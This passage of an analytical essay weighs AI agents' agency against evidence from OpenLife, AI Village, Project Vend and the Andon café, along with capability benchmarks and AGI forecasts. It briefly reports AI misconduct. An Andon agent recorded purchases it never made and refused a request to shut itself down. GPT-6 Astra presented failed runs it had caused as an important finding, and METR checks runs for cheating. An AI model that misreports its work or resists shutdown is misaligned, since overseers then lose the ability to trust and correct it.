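Masumori and colleagues call the deployment a proof of concept and acknowledge other possible explanations for the results. The most serious problem is the agent's instructions. OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose standard prompt describes the model as a personal assistant. The prompt included the sentence "You have no independent goals" and instructions not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. It also encouraged the agent to stay silent when it had nothing to do.

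In late April the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the records that the agents read. The steep rise in spontaneous messages followed. An assistant told to stay silent will start few conversations, so removing the instructions might have been enough to cause the rise. The models might also have been role-playing the artificial life described to them.

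Comparing four groups of agents could separate these explanations. One group would keep the old instructions, one would lose only the ban on independent goals, one would receive only the new description, and one would have both changes. If agents without the ban became active even under a dull description, such as "a program on a server", there would be less reason to suspect they were playing a part.

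People also did much of the maintenance. They opened accounts, repaired failures and added tools and processes throughout the run, often at the agents' request. A seventh agent, kei, changed code under human supervision. Masumori and colleagues defend these changes as part of their method, because self-maintenance can be studied only in a system that is free to change. That is a good reason to allow the changes, but they make it hard to tell who was maintaining the system. A log of who noticed each fault, who designed the repair and who carried it out would help.

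Finally, the agents could find out what the experiment was about. The researchers left its aims out of the prompts but did not hide them. By its sixth day, the agent sami openlife was describing itself in *Day 6* as a founding member of Their Inc., a company to which the lead researcher belongs. It later discussed in *Three Signs on the Same Cliff* whether "Living AI" and "ALIFE" were the right labels for it.

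The agent's posts also cast doubt on one of the researchers' examples. The researchers cite sami choosing a name and rewriting its self-description after the costly wakings as evidence that a threat to survival can reorganise how an agent describes itself. But sami writes that its creator first asked whether it wanted a name of its own. The same post says that sami had thirty days before it would have to earn a living or die. Sami may have dramatised this to attract readers, but if somebody did set that deadline, survival was at least partly an external goal.

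The basic income accidentally tested the organisational reading. From 9 May, the agents no longer had to earn anything to keep running. If their self-started activity was mainly an effort to survive, it should have become less common, but its share of messages stayed high. This is only slight evidence against the organisational reading, because the agents still had to stay within 15 dollars a day and the researchers changed other parts of the system in the same weeks.

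### Doing a task and finding one

Masumori and colleagues found that the models were much worse at identifying tasks that would help them survive than at carrying out tasks somebody gave them.

They give two reasons why the agents failed to earn a living. First, the agents' machinery for sustained, self-directed work was inadequate, though it improved as the researchers developed it. Second, the internet is designed for people. Websites require phone numbers and identity documents, and use puzzles to keep programs out. A capable person without a phone, a bank account or proof of identity would also find it hard to make 15 dollars a day online. The agents' low income is therefore a poor measure of how well they chose their tasks.

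The researchers also did not give the same agents an equivalent task for comparison. Such a comparison could use three identical agents with the same accounts and tools. One would know only that its balance pays for its computing, another would be told to earn 15 dollars a day, and the third would get a list of paid jobs. If only the third made a living, the difficulty would be in finding work. If the second did as well as the third and only the first failed, the first agent's problem would be that it never set itself a clear goal.

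Masumori and colleagues suggest dividing the agent into an upper layer that sets concrete tasks and a lower layer that carries them out. This would help an agent that never states a task much more than one that readily states tasks nobody would pay for.

### A village, a shop and a café

Other long deployments offer a partial comparison, because their goals were set in advance. The AI Village gives several models their own computers and a shared group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of an AI-run shop in the company's offices. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a café managed by Mona, an agent belonging to Andon Labs, which also helped set up Anthropic's shop.

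| Deployment | Duration | Goal | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | April to December 2025, a few hours each weekday | 16 goals, each lasting one to four weeks | At first, people advised the agents in the chat. Later, staff stepped in mainly when agents gave up or got stuck. | About 2,000 dollars for charity, 200 dollars in merchandise sales and 98 newsletter subscribers |
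| Project Vend | About a month in 2025, then a longer second phase | Run a shop at a profit | People stocked the shelves, delivered goods and rescued the agents from bad deals. | Losses at first, but few losing weeks by December |
| Andon Café | Since March 2026 | Run a café at a profit | Baristas made the coffee, and Andon Labs gave technical help. | 93.8% of the starting money gone by June |

#### Free time in the village

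The AI Village also had weeks without an assigned goal, which makes it the closest comparison with OpenLife. According to AI Digest, which runs the project, the agents stayed busy. In one free week in August 2025, an agent wrote an eight-article newsletter and another played the number puzzle 2048, but the group spent most of its time documenting faults in the platform that were probably its own mistakes. In October, agents that had to choose their own goals made art, news digests and bots. During a July holiday they went on repairing the online shops from their previous assignment. (An AI system wrote these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.)

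So the agents stay active after their assignments end, although some of that activity is left over from earlier assignments. "Do whatever you like" is also a kind of instruction, which an agent may take to mean that it should produce something. The village agents also didn't have to pay for their computing, so nothing they chose to do could keep them running.

The village agents GPT-5 and o3 worked on spreadsheets for weeks instead of their assigned tasks. Tekofsky points out that AI companies clearly didn't intend such tendencies. These tendencies are the models' own goals only in a weak sense, since a habit can also produce endless spreadsheets. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if o3 had lost access to its spreadsheet program and found another way to make spreadsheets.

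Newer models stayed on task better but did not always get better results. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the village agents repeated their charity appeal in 2026 and raised only 510 dollars. People had helped the agents through the chat in 2025 but could no longer join it, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. The agents also directed most of their publicity at other AI systems. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The volume of an agent's activity is therefore a poor measure of whether it is achieving anything.

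#### Shopkeepers under supervision

According to Willison's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shopkeeper in the project's first phase, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It still lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. Anthropic then switched to newer models and gave the shopkeeper better tools, such as an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It also made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

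A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic mostly stopped this with more forceful instructions. Tools, rules and corrections from people therefore contributed a lot to the shop's improvement, along with better models. That fits Masumori and colleagues' finding that agents do better when somebody else defines the work.

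By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, was saying he didn't think people could run the vending machine much better. He made the remark at a business conference and gave no figures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His company promotes AI-run businesses, so this is weak evidence. He did admit that the agents work best in simple operations. When about 25 journalists tested another of the company's agents, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It also refused a request to terminate itself, but it had refused many other requests, including one for edible insects.

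#### A café that doesn't cover its costs

The café shows that a short trial can be misleading. It took in more than 4,000 dollars in its first fourteen days, including 952 dollars from a customer who wanted to give away 300 free coffees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By June, Mona had only 18,486 of its original 300,000 kronor left. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the language model alone cost at least as much as the café took in. On those days, the café was like an animal that uses at least as much energy looking for food as it gets from eating.

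Poor memory caused some of the waste. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the limit on how much text the model can read at once, because Mona forgets old orders when they fall outside that limit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which manages the company's shop in San Francisco, forgot a staff policy it had written itself, and an agent that loses track of its own decisions can't keep to a plan for months.

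When asked whether it wanted the café to make a lot of money, Mona replied, "We have to make money because otherwise we cannot survive." Andon Labs had told it to run a profitable café, so the reply is only weak evidence that it had a goal of its own. It is also unclear what "we" refers to, since the café, the name and the debts carried over when Andon Labs replaced the underlying model, Google's Gemini, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nextgov/FCW, which reported the change, also reports that a barista found the new Mona much more demanding about stock and sales.

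## How AI compares with human cognition, and what forecasters expect

The last of the forecast's five claims is that artificial agents will match human cognition in some domains. Whether they already do depends on the domain and on what "match" means. A café that loses money shows little about how well the models running it would do other work. In the same months, closely related models helped solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

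An AI could match human cognition in three senses. It could produce work as good as a person's, be as reliable as a competent colleague, or, most demandingly, get its results by the same mental process. A pocket calculator multiplies as well as any accountant and makes fewer errors, but it doesn't use memorized times tables as a person does.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out as numbers get larger but do so irregularly. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, mathematicians already had a good estimate of it, Li(x). The hypothesis is equivalent to a strict limit on the error, for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards:

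$|\pi(x) - \text{Li}(x)| \leq C\sqrt{x}\,\log x, \quad \text{Li}(x) = \displaystyle\int_2^x \dfrac{dt}{\log t}$

The number of primes up to $10^{100}$, for example, has 98 digits, and the estimate gets roughly the first half of them right.

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted it. Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them.

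A proof checker cannot determine whether the theorem is the right one. Experts still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Confirming the statement is much easier than checking the proof, because the experts only have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. The two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed the proof within a day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

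Judged by output, this proof is better than anything mathematicians had managed in 167 years. It is less clear how much credit the AI deserves. The headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits only AI, but Alpöge's account, as summarised by MoveTheNeedle.news, describes a collaboration. He began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards an area where he could try to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that a mathematician with Claude can do what no mathematician had done alone, but weaker evidence that Claude could have done it without Alpöge.

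The proof was one of several successes. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems.

### Time horizons in software

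For software there is a more systematic comparison with people. METR measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail more often than it succeeds, where the length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it:

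1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is normally the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools such as the ability to run code. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
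3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*.

One way to write the curve is:

$p(t) = \dfrac{1}{1 + (t/T)^k}$

T is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals T. The number *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those figures make *k* about 0.81, which implies that the model had about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and that it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks about half a minute long. The half-minute figure is a long extrapolation, but it gives an idea of how different equal output and equal reliability can be. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

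In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In March 2025, the longest was about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times as long in a year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for models from 2019 to 2025.

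The 27-hour figure refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR times people who are new to each task, whom it compares to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

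#### How solid the numbers are

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the same held for the newest figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

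People also fail at these tasks, but METR bases its human completion times only on successful attempts. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks is therefore being compared with people who also fail some of them.

Collecting human results to compare AI with is becoming the main constraint on measurement. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If AI time horizons keep doubling at the present rate, the set would be out of date within months.

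A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, since they are designed to be self-contained and gradable by a program. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that the horizons benchmarks imply at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. By the first ratio, a model with a benchmark horizon of 11 hours would have a horizon of about 20 minutes on real work. Naam estimated the benchmark figures from a general index of ability, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

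### Work that somebody pays for

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real projects that freelancers had completed for pay. An agent gets the brief and the files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent managed that on 2.5% of the projects in 2025. Nearly half of the agents' failures involved poor work, and more than a third involved incomplete or malformed files. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% took thirteen months and, on 240 projects, amounts to a rise from 6 successes to 99.

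The 41.3% is closer to human level than it looks. Suppose two equally good freelancers both did every project, and judges called a tie in a share *q* of cases. Each freelancer would then do at least as well as the other with probability:

$\dfrac{1-q}{2} + q = \dfrac{1+q}{2}$

With ties in a fifth of cases, that is 60%, so an AI system could equal the freelancers and still score well below 100%.

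Epoch AI holds models to a stricter standard by testing them on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), markers used the same checklist they would apply to an employee. A model had to meet every requirement before Epoch would consider handing over the task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

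In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to copy from but produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a simple chart.

The next round, in November, included two newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

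The "none on any task" result makes AI look less capable than it is, for two reasons. First, an attempt must meet every requirement on a checklist. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets them all only 36% of the time. Second, Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep showing people ahead on the remaining tasks.

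#### Tasks that need judgement

People outperform AI most clearly on tasks where nobody can say exactly what a good answer looks like. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are roughly what one would expect from Jaeger's claim about ill-defined problems. But the gap is closing even on these tasks. A year ago METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

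A less philosophical explanation is that models lack judgement because they have had less training in it. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is simple when a program can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent progress has sped up on measures drawn mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. If developers find a good way to reward judgement and the gap closes, the problem was training, but if the gap persists, Jaeger's explanation becomes more plausible.

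### Moving a body

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. With so few episodes, its true success rate is probably between 51% and 71%. That is remarkable for a general-purpose model, but people are much more reliable at everyday movements. A simulation also leaves out much of what makes a body hard to control, such as worn joints.

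METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time horizon measure from software to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons were growing exponentially there too, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### One model at several levels

A single model shows how uneven the comparison is. GPT-6 Astra took all four of these tests in 2026:

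| Test | What counts as success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Correct answers to very difficult problems | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Winning unfamiliar games in few actions | 99.9% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Meeting the requirements for an employee's work | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a freelancer's | about 21% |

The average of these figures, 71%, does not mean that Astra is 71% of the way to a human mind. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every step is the same size. This applies to the time horizon too, even though its unit is hours. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the first is much easier for AI.

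*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ethan Mollick's label for Fable 5.2, "Jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that equals people across all domains. The label describes the results well, but it doesn't settle whether a mind with such uneven abilities counts as general. The forecast doesn't depend on that question, because it requires only "some domains". If equal output is enough, AI has matched or passed people in at least two, mathematics and well-specified programming.

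### The same answer by another route

The time-horizon data contain a hint that AI systems and people solve tasks differently, and equal output is not evidence that they solve them the same way. Fithian compared how long 228 tasks take people with how difficult they are for 26 AI systems. The difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30, although the longer tasks are fifteen times as much work for a person. If models solved these tasks the way people do, what made a task longer for people should generally have made it harder for the models too.

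Models' success rates also vary sharply between tasks that take people about the same time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People would show some of this unevenness too, since a database specialist may be very bad at graphics. A fairer test would check whether a model's pattern of failures differs from those of individual people more than theirs differ from one another.

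The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to interpret. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 50 pages a day, it would take nearly 14 years to read. So far the proof has established only that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians usually also want a proof to explain why.

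The proof's length alone is poor evidence of an alien way of thinking, because formal proofs are always much longer than ordinary ones. They spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. Alpöge also recognised Claude's late suggestion as crucial, so at least one of its ideas made sense to a human expert. Somebody may yet find a short proof inside the long one.

### Whether the features of organisms helped

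Good results support Sharov's theory only if agency, as well as computation, helped produce them. The systems that produced these results do pursue goals, adapt and construct things in the functional sense. For example, an agent writing a proof in Lean pursues a goal somebody gave it, runs the checker, reads the error and tries another step, building tools as it needs them.

But they might have done as well without these features. The best evidence that one of the features helped comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra did far better when its reasoning carried over between steps than when it could keep only its own notes. An agent needs that kind of memory to adapt.

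Tools may also matter. In its study of whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models can't use outside tools. That would fit Sharov's view, but Epoch AI gives another possible explanation: developers have recently concentrated on training models with tools, so models without them have improved less. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could easily have missed a change.

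A direct experiment would give one model a set of unsolved problems under three conditions, with the same amount of computing in each. In the first, the model could only write an answer. In the second, it could also use tools. In the third, it could use tools and keep notes from problem to problem. If it solved as many problems in the first condition as in the third, its success would be due to computation rather than agency.

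On the organisational reading, the goal belonged to Alpöge, who had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Claude's weights would have been just as intact if the search had failed. None of the tests made a model's survival depend on its success, yet the models reached or passed human level. This counts against the idea that a system must maintain itself before it can think well about hard problems.

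This doesn't rule out the idea entirely. Models do best when a person has chosen the problem and a program can check the answer, and worst when they have to decide what is worth doing. OpenLife's agents had the same weakness. People have needs and interests that help them choose, and perhaps a machine that has none will always choose badly. But the training explanation accounts for the same facts with fewer assumptions, and it fits better with the recent improvement at designing tests.

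### What forecasters expect

Three forecasts from 2026 differ by more than twenty years, though their questions are different. The slowest comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polled experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) in April and May. It asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

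The word "every" in that question makes the forecast date later, because a single profession can delay it. The word "assuming" makes it earlier, because the date leaves out the possibility that it won't happen. If an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that it won't happen this century, a median of 2050 means they see only a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) of it happening by then. The panels also answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

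In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about advanced AI, expect much faster progress. All of them think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will follow before 2028.

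The forecasters reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending the trend in how much work Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The trend in how much researchers say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The forecasters' own mathematical model, fitted to the latest evidence, gives February 2027.

Several of the methods draw on evidence from one company, which makes their close agreement less impressive. The biggest influence was METR's estimate of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. If that estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. The estimate also surprised the forecasters, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November below 4%. They looked for the fault in their model but reached no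 strong conclusion. The model is therefore not a very secure basis for the next forecast, although its error was to predict too little acceleration.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

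| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panels | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster) |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
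| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

The different wording explains only some of the disagreement. Beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it about twenty years sooner than the panels expect the lesser feat. Part of this dispute will soon be open to testing. Suppose somebody trusts Lifland and colleagues and Erdil equally, and takes their chances of such AI before 2028 as 50% and 15%. If it hasn't arrived by then, that person should trust Erdil more, with a weight of:

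$\dfrac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.5} \approx 0.63$

If it has arrived, the weight falls to 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23.

Short-term forecasts can be checked against results. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months to go, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast seemed far too low. The figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the March correction may have been a bigger mistake than the forecast it replaced.

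All these questions are about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will have goals of its own or keep itself going. A collection of separate services like Drexler's could outperform professionals at all office work, and make all the forecasts come true, without containing any agent that has anything to gain or lose. A robot that rebuilt its own worn parts, and would fall apart if it stopped, might satisfy the organisational reading, but if it were no more intelligent than a beetle, it would not count towards any of these forecasts.

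A forecasting question about organism-like agency would need an observable event. For example, forecasters could estimate whether, before 2030, an AI agent will cover its own computing costs for a full year without being told to earn money and without anyone repairing it or finding it customers. OpenLife's agents had plenty of help and sold only one book, for five dollars.
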